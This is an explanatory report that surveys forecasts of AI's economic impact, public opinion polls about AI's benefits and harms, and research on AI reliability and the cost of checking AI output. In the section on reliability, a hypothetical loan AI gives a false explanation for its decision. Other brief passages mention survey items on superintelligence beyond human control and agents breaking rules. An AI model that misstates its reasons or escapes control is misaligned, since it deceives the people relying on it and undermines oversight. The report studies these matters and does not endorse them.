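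Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would lead to about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 than slow progress would. The economists they surveyed forecast labor force participation of 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. Applied to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million, which Karger and colleagues round down. They note that this estimate has the same weakness as LEAP's gaps.

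Economists still expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress. This is consistent with lower labor force participation because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Whether lower participation is a loss depends on why people stop looking, since the rate falls both when someone retires early on a comfortable income and when someone gives up after a year of rejections.

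Forecasts of household income suggest that most of the gains would go to people who are already rich. Economists' growth forecasts imply that the US economy in 2050 would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in their overall forecast, but they expect median household income, after inflation, to be only about 7% higher ($100,000 against $93,175). Under rapid progress, AI experts expect much faster growth than economists do but lower median household income, at $95,000. They also expect workers' share of economic output to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 40%.

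Economists did not forecast that this extra wealth would make Americans happier. Their median forecast for US life satisfaction in 2050 was 6.7 with slow progress and 6.5 with rapid progress. Superforecasters said 7.0 in every scenario.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

People can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", but Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

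The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooled the distributions and split the total variance into parts. For growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For participation in 2050, disagreement within a given scenario accounted for 40% of the variance and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.2%.

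This result arises partly because economists expect AI to have only a moderate effect on growth. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.3% with rapid AI progress and 2.4% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%. Their overall forecasts differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. If they both thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same disagreement would make their forecasts differ by 5.5 points. So the study shows only that beliefs about capabilities matter little among people who expect even very capable AI to have moderate effects.

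The scenarios also combine research, coding and robotics. An economist who imagines excellent software but poor robots could choose the same scenario as one who imagines both working well, and the analysis would treat their disagreement about technology as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios similarly.

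Opinions about AI progress may have shifted since this study. LEAP respondents in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than this study's respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts.

### What AI companies' leaders promise

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most detailed forecasts. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes what might happen if everything goes right in the five to ten years after "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, arrives. He pictures it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in that time.

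Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same small group of researchers often makes them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. If a lack of talent is holding back progress, and many discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of AI scientists could work on them in parallel and speed up progress at least tenfold. Amodei doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them.

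This is a reasonable argument, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers who succeed once tend to get better labs and more money, which could explain some of their later successes. Also, after someone has made a discovery, it is much easier to see that it was waiting to be made.

Financial Express' *‘AI could make humans live up to 150 years’* lists the essay's health predictions, which include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, at least 95% fewer cancer deaths and a human lifespan of 150 years. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and also called for slower development.

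LEAP's forecast of 500,000 deaths from three infectious diseases in 2050 doesn't rule this out, since a cure can exist without reaching everyone who needs it. Amodei makes the same distinction, but he thinks medicines usually get used once companies have developed them. The forecasters are more doubtful that this happens in poor countries, and the millions of recent deaths from treatable diseases support their doubt.

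The life expectancy forecasts are harder to reconcile. Even with rapid progress, the median expert forecasts a US life expectancy of 95 in 2100, which is 55 years below Amodei's figure of 150. Period life expectancy rises as soon as death rates fall, so a rise to 150 would not take 150 years to appear. If a treatment for ageing reached most Americans in the 2040s, period life expectancy would rise well before 2100.

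OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports Amodei's view that AI could push growth in advanced economies to 10–15% a year. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) treats sustained growth of 10–20% as plausible, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*.

Amodei says that AI "could" do this, and the experts don't entirely disagree. The median LEAP expert sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth if progress is rapid. Amodei's best case is compatible with the experts' median, but readers who take the best case as a forecast will expect two or three times the growth that the median expert does.

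Others in the industry go further. Elon Musk endorsed a post by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advising people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop interprets this as growth of 100% a year, though two doublings over the decade would require only about 15% a year. No group's median forecast in Karger and colleagues' study was close to 30%.

Amodei is less confident about poor countries. His "dream scenario" for them is growth of 20% a year, compared with the LEAP median of about 6%. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If its population stayed constant, sub-Saharan Africa would reach today's American level in about 20 years at 20% growth and about 62 years at 6%.

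Karger and colleagues cite a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that whole classes of jobs will disappear even as AI creates unprecedented wealth, and Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. The median economist expects unemployment of 6% in 2030 even if AI progress is rapid.

Amodei thinks life can still be meaningful without economically useful work, because people get meaning mostly from their relationships and enjoy games and sports even though others are better at them. The LEAP forecasters who worried about a crisis of purpose were less sure. Amodei also expects AI to help cure or prevent most mental illness, which affects hundreds of millions of people. That should raise average life satisfaction directly, unlike longer lives. The panel's forecasts of life satisfaction are flat, which suggests that most of its members don't expect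 such a large reduction in mental illness by 2040.

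## What does the public want from AI?

Most of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed wanted AI to improve their work or make their lives easier, and fewer than one in ten mainly wanted it to solve problems like disease or poverty. Americans who picked their hopes from a list put curing disease first. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies involved different people and very different questions.

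### The magic-wand question

Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to its December 2025 interviews, and people took part in 70 languages. Anthropic explains that with the interviewing tool, Claude drafts questions, researchers revise them, and Claude then holds each conversation, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers.

Two participants posted their transcripts online, in *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *what the ai*. In both, the interviewer first asks what the person last used a chatbot for, then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and AI could help "with anything in your life". Anthropic's published version of the question leaves out "in your life", which probably matters because those words invite a personal wish. Also, a person who has just described a coding task is likely to be thinking of AI as a chatbot.

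The main wishes, as Claude classified them, were:

| Main wish | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to focus on harder, more valuable work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Personal growth, wellbeing, companionship |
| Life management | 13.5% | Schedules, planning, less to keep in mind |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
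| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Solving problems such as disease, poverty and climate change |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Personal teaching, new skills |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making art, games, music, films or books |

The other 1% didn't express a wish.

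Although the magic wand question set no technical limits, a good assistant could grant most of these wishes. The large gains that people associate with AGI mostly fall under societal transformation, where health care was the most common theme, followed by education. Many of the people who raised health care had lost relatives, lived with chronic illness or watched someone they loved get a wrong diagnosis. One Polish software engineer hoped that AI would help find a cure for a daughter's neural disorder. The 90% of people whose wishes fell into other categories may still care about cures, since they were thinking about help in their own lives and Claude recorded only one wish per person.

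Giving each person one label also hides how much people's wishes overlap. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit, but only 11.1% were classified under time freedom. One participant, who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508*, wanted help with research, organising and planning because small tasks kept piling up across several side projects. When asked for more detail, this participant described wanting to conduct a symphony without having to play every instrument. That wish could count as life management, professional excellence or creative expression.

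### How productivity became time with family

Follow-up questions led many people from talking about productivity to talking about their families, and moved them out of the work categories. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

Anthropic takes people's answers to the follow-up questions to be their underlying hopes. They may be, but the questions also steer people toward such answers. In the posted transcript, Claude asks "what does that free you up to actually do?" This assumes that AI will free up time and asks for something beyond the task itself, so few people would answer that they want to do more routine work, such as sending email.

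The question doesn't determine the answer, though. The would-be conductor talked about creative control and never mentioned family, and professional excellence was still the largest category after all the follow-ups. Researchers could measure how much the probing mattered by classifying everyone's first answer separately and comparing it with the final one.

When Claude asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81% said yes. AI most often helped by making them more productive (32%), followed by acting as a thinking partner (17%). Nearly a fifth of respondents mentioned that checking AI's work, or rising expectations from clients and employers, used up the time they had saved. A freelance software engineer in France said that the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all.

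The 81% figure should be heavily discounted, because people who find a product useless tend to stop using it and so don't get the invitation. Anthropic's follow-up analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), acknowledges that the company reached only users of personal accounts who chose to respond. The company also had to infer facts such as their occupation from passing remarks.

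Anthropic was also studying its own customers. It chose the questions, its model conducted the interviews and sorted the answers, and its staff selected the quotations. Some participants may have been more polite about AI because they were talking to one. Anthropic sells an AI assistant, so it has an interest in finding that people want a better one, though none of this means that the wishes are invented.

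Anthropic argues that asking about hopes before fears can't explain why the two so often appear in the same interview. If the order were the cause, the overlap should be about the same on every topic, but people who mentioned a benefit were 1.6 to 3 times as likely to mention the matching harm, depending on the topic. This is a fair argument about the overlap, but it doesn't show that the interviews capture how hopeful people are in general.

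### What Americans hope for

Anthropic (2026) has also surveyed the general public. For the first round of its Anthropic Public Record, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and weighted the results to match the population. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Technological progress and making life easier in general tied at 23%.

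If people had picked three items at random, about 18% would have chosen each one. Far more than that chose curing disease, but only slightly more chose making life easier. This is almost the reverse of the interviews, where wishes for an easier life were much more common than wishes for cures.

The format explains at least part of the reversal. People who see curing cancer on a list will find it hard to leave out, even if they wouldn't have thought of it in a conversation about chatbots. The samples also differ. Only about 6% of Americans in the Public Record used AI every day for both work and personal life, and Claude users who volunteer for an interview are probably much closer to that group than to the average American.

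The difference is clearest in attitudes to work. Professional excellence was the top wish in the interviews. In the Public Record, most Americans didn't want AI involved in their own jobs for most of the 14 tasks the survey covered. About 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but nearly half didn't want AI involved even in the tasks where they rated it highest.

The two studies' results are more similar on companionship. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the lowest-ranked hopes in the Public Record. In the interviews, personal transformation ranked second, but only 21% of the people in that category wanted mental health support and 5% wanted romance with an AI, or about 3% and 0.7% of all interviewees.

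### What Americans expect

Most Americans seem to both hope that AI will bring cures and believe that it will. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. For the US economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one.

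In the September 2026 CBS News poll, most Americans likewise thought that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Some were also optimistic that it would make tasks easier, but on balance people expected AI to create more problems than it solves. Many also distrust the companies that promise these benefits. Four months earlier, CBS News (2026) had asked 2,064 adults what AI companies are trying to encourage the use of AI for. Some 71% said scientific and medical advances and 68% said making tasks easier, but 78% said replacing human workers and 78% said giving the companies more power.

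Americans are less enthusiastic about AI in medical care than in medical research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over 20 years. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Americans as divided about AI's impact on health care. CBS News (2026) found in March that people were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but much less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or driving their taxis. These views are consistent, since someone may welcome AI discovering a cancer drug and still want a human doctor to make the diagnosis.

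The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 seems gloomier, partly because none of the four benefits The Pulse of NH reported from it concerns health. The table shows how many adults saw a "big chance" of each.

| Possible benefit of AI's growth | Big chance |
|---|---|
| Making everyday tasks easier | 34% |
| US dominance in AI technology | 30% |
| Making people more productive | 20% |
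| Creating many new jobs | 13% |

Some of the two-thirds of Americans who didn't say there was a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier may still expect it to. On productivity, 20% saw a big chance, 38% saw little or no chance, and about 42% were somewhere in between or didn't answer.

People answer much more positively when asked whether AI could do something, which is easier to agree with than the claim that there is a big chance it will. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports on a July 2026 HarrisX poll in which 72% of registered voters agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks. Companies and critics can therefore both accurately quote polls that support their views.

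In the ABC poll, 52% of Americans saw little or no chance of AI creating many new jobs. Views of AI's effect on national power are more favourable. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* describes an April 2026 poll that asked registered voters whether AI helps or hurts in six areas. US competitiveness was the only one where more people thought it helps (38%) than hurts (32%). None of the nine categories of wishes in the interviews covers an advantage for one's country, perhaps because few people would use a magic wand for that.

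Americans are also more likely to say AI is good for them personally than good for society. In the ABC poll, 50% called it good for them and 42% called it good for society. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reports a similar gap in a November 2025 poll, where 50% called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it a good thing for society.

But many of the people who call AI good for them may not feel strongly about it. In the April 2026 Fox poll, respondents could say that AI makes no difference to their personal lives, and 43% did. Another 26% said it helps, and 30% said it hurts. In the ABC poll, only 3% called AI extremely good for them, and 15% called it extremely bad.

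The setting also seems to matter in education. A third of Anthropic's interviewees mentioned learning as a benefit, and almost all of them had experienced it themselves. But Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that only 27% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll think AI will improve schools, while nearly two-thirds think it will make education worse. A pupil with homework due tomorrow has more reason to cheat than an adult who uses AI to learn trigonometry for pleasure.

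American opinion also became more negative during 2026, after Anthropic had collected its data for both studies. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten adults in the Gallup survey thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, and nearly half of those under 30 thought so.

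### Richer and poorer countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI by international standards. Stanford HAI's report draws on an annual Ipsos survey, which questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Across these countries, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. The share who said such products make them nervous also rose, to 52%.

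Saving time was again a popular benefit. Globally, 56% expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, as did 78% in China. Fewer people expected AI to make their own job better, with a global average of 40% and 33% in the United States. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous about AI than people in Southeast Asia. But between 2022 and 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

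Anthropic's interviews show a similar regional pattern, though the differences are smaller. Claude rated about 24% of interviews in sub-Saharan Africa and 26% in Latin America and the Caribbean as negative about AI overall, compared with about 35% in North America and 36% in Western Europe. We'd expect smaller differences among people who had all chosen to use the same product.

The interviews are more useful on what people in different regions want:

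- Entrepreneurship was especially popular in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. People there often saw AI as a way to start a business without the money or staff it would normally take. One entrepreneur in Uganda said that funding is very hard to get for someone outside the US or UK.
- Learning was the main wish of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, against 8% worldwide. Many mentioned teacher shortages and the cost of private tutors.
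- Life management was most popular in rich Western countries, particularly in North America and Oceania. One person described the problem there as "cognitive scarcity rather than time poverty".
- East Asia had the highest shares for personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%). People often linked the money to family duties, such as paying for their parents' retirement.

Some of these figures come from small samples. Anthropic interviewed about 23,000 people in North America but fewer than 500 in Central Asia. Even in a random sample of 500, a result of 14% would have a margin of error of about three points, and this sample was not random because the participants volunteered.

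People in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI, and Anthropic suggests that this is because they tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead and worry less about jobs. Worry about jobs was the strongest predictor of how people felt about AI overall. Anthropic also suggests that AI may not have entered their daily work yet, so losing a job to it seems abstract.

The evidence for that last explanation is mixed. In a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, cited by Stanford HAI, over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. If that is right, people in these countries are hopeful despite seeing plenty of AI. However, the survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Other data in the same Stanford report show that AI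 use rises with national income, which fits Anthropic's explanation better.

The same sampling problem could exaggerate optimism in other cross-country surveys. For example, Ipsos (2026) also conducted its autumn 2025 survey for Google online, with about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries. Where many people lack internet access, an online sample leaves out those least likely to benefit from AI soon.

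### When people expect the changes

Few polls cover when people expect the benefits to come, but the Swedish study *When Will AI Transform Society?* does. Between June and October 2024, researchers at Umeå University invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online or on paper, and 1,026 did. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. The table groups their answers.

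| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| AI doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

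Medicine is the only one of the six that most Swedes expected at all. Similar numbers expected higher living standards and mass unemployment, but about two-thirds of those who predicted mass unemployment thought it would come within ten years, compared with half of those who predicted better living standards. If these expectations are typical, many people think they will live through mass unemployment before they see much of the wealth from AI.

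The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. They left out the question about AI doing all jobs, which they considered neither good nor bad in itself, and found three groups:

- **Optimists** (47%) nearly all expected medical breakthroughs, and 60% expected better living standards. Only 21% expected mass unemployment and 14% serious damage to democracy.
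- **Ambivalents** (42%) mostly expected medical breakthroughs too (81%), but about 70% expected mass unemployment and a similar share expected damage to democracy. Only 30% expected better living standards.
- **Sceptics** (11%) expected little of anything. A third expected medical breakthroughs, and none expected better living standards.

The two large groups differ little in their belief in medical progress, but they disagree about whether ordinary people will be better off and how much harm AI will do. Education was the strongest predictor of which group people belonged to, and more educated people were more likely to be optimists. The researchers suggest that less educated people may doubt that the benefits will reach them.

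Anthropic concluded from its interviews that hope and alarm coexist within people rather than dividing them into camps. The Swedish results only partly support this. The ambivalent group fits this description well, but the optimists are more numerous, and most of them didn't expect any of the harms on the list. Anthropic's interviewer asked everyone for both a hope and a concern, which makes mixed feelings easier to find. The number of groups in the Swedish data is also uncertain, because one standard statistical criterion favoured three and another four.

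Most Swedish respondents in 2024 thought that AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. Of the 28% who thought it would, nearly half expected it within ten years, and only about a fifth said it would take more than 20. Respondents disagreed mainly about whether AGI would happen at all. According to the study's abstract, they projected AGI beyond 20 years, but the timing data don't show this.

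More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as people (28%). Some of them may have imagined an AI that could outwit governments without being able to do every job, such as cutting hair. The wording probably mattered too. As the researchers point out, experts in the AI Impacts survey gave much later dates when asked about occupations, so asking about "all types of jobs" may have made Swedes more sceptical about AGI.

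## Do people expect AI they can rely on?

In surveys, people mostly describe reliability as a worry, and as something they need before they can enjoy AI's other benefits. None of the nine categories of wishes in Anthropic's interviews was about dependable AI, yet unreliability was the most common concern. These findings are compatible because someone who wishes for an assistant to run their schedule assumes it will get the dates right.

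### Helpful and often wrong

After asking people about their wishes, Anthropic's interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. The most common concern was unreliability, which 26.7% of people raised. It covers invented facts, fake citations and checking that takes so long that it defeats the purpose. Jobs and the economy came second at 22.3%, and loss of human autonomy third at 21.9%. Anthropic notes that many people raised unreliability alongside other worries, and not as their main one. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of people's overall view of AI, so unreliability may not be the concern that matters most to them.

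Anthropic also searched each full interview for five pairs of matching benefits and harms. In one pair, 22% of people raised better decisions as a benefit, while 37% raised unreliability as a harm. (The 37% figure is higher than 26.7% because it includes people who discussed unreliability at any point in the interview.) In the other four pairs, more people raised the benefit than the harm. For example, 50% raised saving time as a benefit, while 18% raised the matching harm.

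The way Anthropic matched the pairs may explain part of this result. Unreliability can spoil almost any use of AI, not just help with decisions. A programmer whose chatbot keeps inventing functions has reason to complain about unreliability, even if they never wanted help with a decision.

Of the interviewees who mentioned better decisions, 88% were describing something they had already experienced, as were 79% of those who mentioned unreliability. Only 8% of all interviewees mentioned unreliability as something they expected but hadn't yet seen. The findings are therefore good evidence about the chatbots of 2025, but weaker evidence about what people expect from AGI.

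Nearly half of lawyers reported running into AI's unreliability themselves, and lawyers were also the most likely to report making better decisions with its help. People in law, finance, government and health care raised both unreliability and better decisions at nearly twice the average rate. Perhaps people who use AI for important decisions learn both how much it helps and how much harm its mistakes do.

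The clearest evidence that AI must be reliable before it can deliver other benefits comes from a smaller set of interviews with 125 scientists (Anthropic, 2025). They all wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, but mostly used it for literature reviews, coding and writing. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews, while AI's technical limits came up in 27%. Anthropic recruited these scientists through crowdwork sites, so they may not be typical of their profession.

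The public also seems to care whether AI is good at a task. In the Public Record survey, Anthropic found that Americans were more willing to have AI involved in the kinds of work they thought it did well, though for many, competence wasn't enough.

### What checking costs

One mathematician told Anthropic that, counting the time spent checking AI's output, the work took about as long as it would have without AI. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, while an AI draft takes 10 minutes to get and 20 to check. If the draft contains a serious error, the user discards it and does the task by hand. If a share *p* of drafts contain such an error, the average time is 30 + 60*p* minutes, so AI saves no time on average when half the drafts do.

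| Drafts with a serious error | Average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 36 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 25% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | None |
| 60% | 66 minutes | 6 minutes lost |

The saving disappears at an error rate of 50%. If checking took 40 minutes, it would disappear at about 17%. If checking took 50 minutes, even a flawless AI would save nothing, because the user wouldn't know it was flawless without checking.

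*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, applied a similar formula to 220 real office tasks, which took experts an average of 404 minutes to do by hand and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 finished them about 90 times as fast as the experts, but graders preferred its work to an expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61%, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. GPT-4o, an older model whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the expert down. With these review times, a model saves time only if graders prefer its work in more than about 28% of comparisons.

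This calculation undervalues AI in one way, because it assumes that the expert redoes every task where a human's version was better. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, they most often rated it acceptable but not as good. But the calculation also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, and the experts put about 3% of the losing work in that category.

Better models produce good enough work more often, but people still need to review it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even if GPT-5's work had always been good enough, reviewing it would have limited the speed-up to 3.6 times. To get far beyond that, people would have to check faster or check less.

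Checking less is tempting, because the time saved is obvious and the missed errors are not. In the invented example, suppose that 20% of drafts contain a serious error and the user catches four out of five of them. The average task then takes 39.6 minutes, a saving of about 20 minutes, but 4% of the finished work contains an error that the user missed. If each missed error costs someone eight and a half hours to sort out, the saving is gone. (This assumes that people make no errors when they work by hand, which is generous to people.)

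Lijo argues that studies should always report this break-even cost, because measuring only time favors people who skip the checking. Lijo cites an experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants who used AI finished faster than those who didn't, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

Lijo also has a mathematical model in which more accurate AI doesn't necessarily lead to fewer errors in finished work. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to sort out if nobody catches it. Someone who wants to minimise the total time should keep checking until the chance of letting an error through falls to about 0.85%. After that, another minute of checking saves less than a minute on average. Reaching this point takes about 12 minutes if 10% of the AI's drafts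 contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. The AI with the 1% error rate therefore saves a lot of time, but the same share of finished work contains an error. That share falls only when the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

If people behave like this, they could suffer from AI's mistakes about as often as before, even as AI gets much better. They would do even worse if they trusted it too much. In the 10% case, a user who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes a task by not checking, but loses 33.5 minutes overall when the time spent dealing with the extra errors is included.

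Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewers checked figures in short company briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. But the reviewer tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts that checking should increase gradually with the error rate. The warning about too much trust has some support, but we don't know whether people adjust their checking as finely as the model assumes.

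### Correct, consistent and honest about its reasons

A system can give correct answers without performing consistently or explaining itself accurately. Imagine that a bank uses AI to decide on loans:

- The AI refuses a creditworthy applicant because of their postcode, and says so. The explanation is accurate, but the decision is wrong.
- It refuses someone who would never have repaid the loan, also because of their postcode, but says that their income was too low. The decision is right, but the explanation is false.
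- It approves an application on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday. Most of its decisions may still be right, but it is inconsistent.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice. This meant that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, even if the decision itself was wrong. Of the respondents, 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, 20% gave it even odds, and 20% thought it likely or very likely.

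Researchers were also asked in 2023 whether at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 could be "trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance, defined as 40–60%. That was just one step higher on a five-step scale than the median answer for 2028, even though this question allowed fifteen more years and required only some systems to qualify.

Researchers may still have expected AI to be reliable in other ways. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. An AI with a long record of good decisions could earn trust in the same way. Explanations matter more without such a record, for example when an AI takes on a new kind of task or when a rare mistake would be disastrous.

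### What researchers think is missing

In its panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) calls a system factual if it does not output false statements. To be trustworthy, a system must also be robust, be understandable to people, and respect human values.

The report describes factuality as "far from solved". As evidence, it notes that the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of late 2024 correctly answered fewer than half of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. That result is two years old, and SimpleQA's creators deliberately chose difficult questions, so it doesn't show how often today's models are wrong in ordinary use.

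The report also explains why the usual remedies are incomplete. Developers can have a model look up documents before it answers, but a model that searches the whole web may repeat false claims or satire. They can also have it check its answers against calculators, databases or formal rules, but this helps most in areas where such tools exist.

About 60% of respondents to the report's survey disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes the respondents as mainly academics. But 59% agreed that trustworthiness, as researchers currently formulate it, is ill-defined, so some of the pessimists may have doubted that anyone could solve a problem without an agreed definition. Other respondents commented that a system can be trustworthy for one purpose and not another, and that researchers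 should aim to reduce risks instead of "solving" trustworthiness.

Respondents most wanted research on new kinds of neural network, which 73% rated as important for factuality and 77% for trustworthiness. For factuality, external fact-checking tools came next at 70%. For trustworthiness, 70% wanted models that could describe their reasoning, and 61% wanted to replace neural networks with models that people can understand. Support for new designs suggests many respondents thought training existing ones further wouldn't be enough. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) introduces a July 2026 follow-up discussion that still treats preventing false outputs as AI's toughest problem.

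Newer research measures how reliably AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools, actually behave. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
- **Robustness:** Does it cope when someone rephrases the request or a tool breaks down?
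- **Predictability:** Does its confidence show when it is likely to be right?
- **Safety:** How often does it break important rules, and how much harm does it do when it does?

Average accuracy can hide all of these. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they can never be sure the second will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average the scores. The first agent gets a perfect 1 and the second gets 0.04.

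Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each model on every task five times, and also tried rephrasing the instructions and deliberately introducing technical faults. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, even though accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. In Anthropic's interviews with scientists, a chemical engineer also complained that AI's answers changed with the phrasing of the question.

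The results on predictability help explain why checking AI answers still takes so much work. Recent models' average confidence matches their average success rate more closely than before. But on the general tasks, their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models it was worse. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show users which 30% of its answers are wrong.

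The headline result probably understates the progress, though. The team left safety out of the overall score so that averages wouldn't hide rare disasters, but the newest models did much better on safety. The consistency score also rewards reliable failure. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, although almost anyone would prefer the second. This could partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of tasks they used cover only a small part of real work.

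Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that more capable AI will automatically be reliable. The objection holds for a system that is always right, since it would also always be consistent, but they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That is a good reason to measure reliability now, but it is less persuasive as a forecast about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because machines that do every task better than human workers would presumably have to be at least as dependable as those workers. Researchers who expect HLMI therefore seem to expect reliable machines too, even if many doubt that the machines will explain themselves. LEAP's definition of AGI requires less, because a system can meet it while doing badly on up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation.

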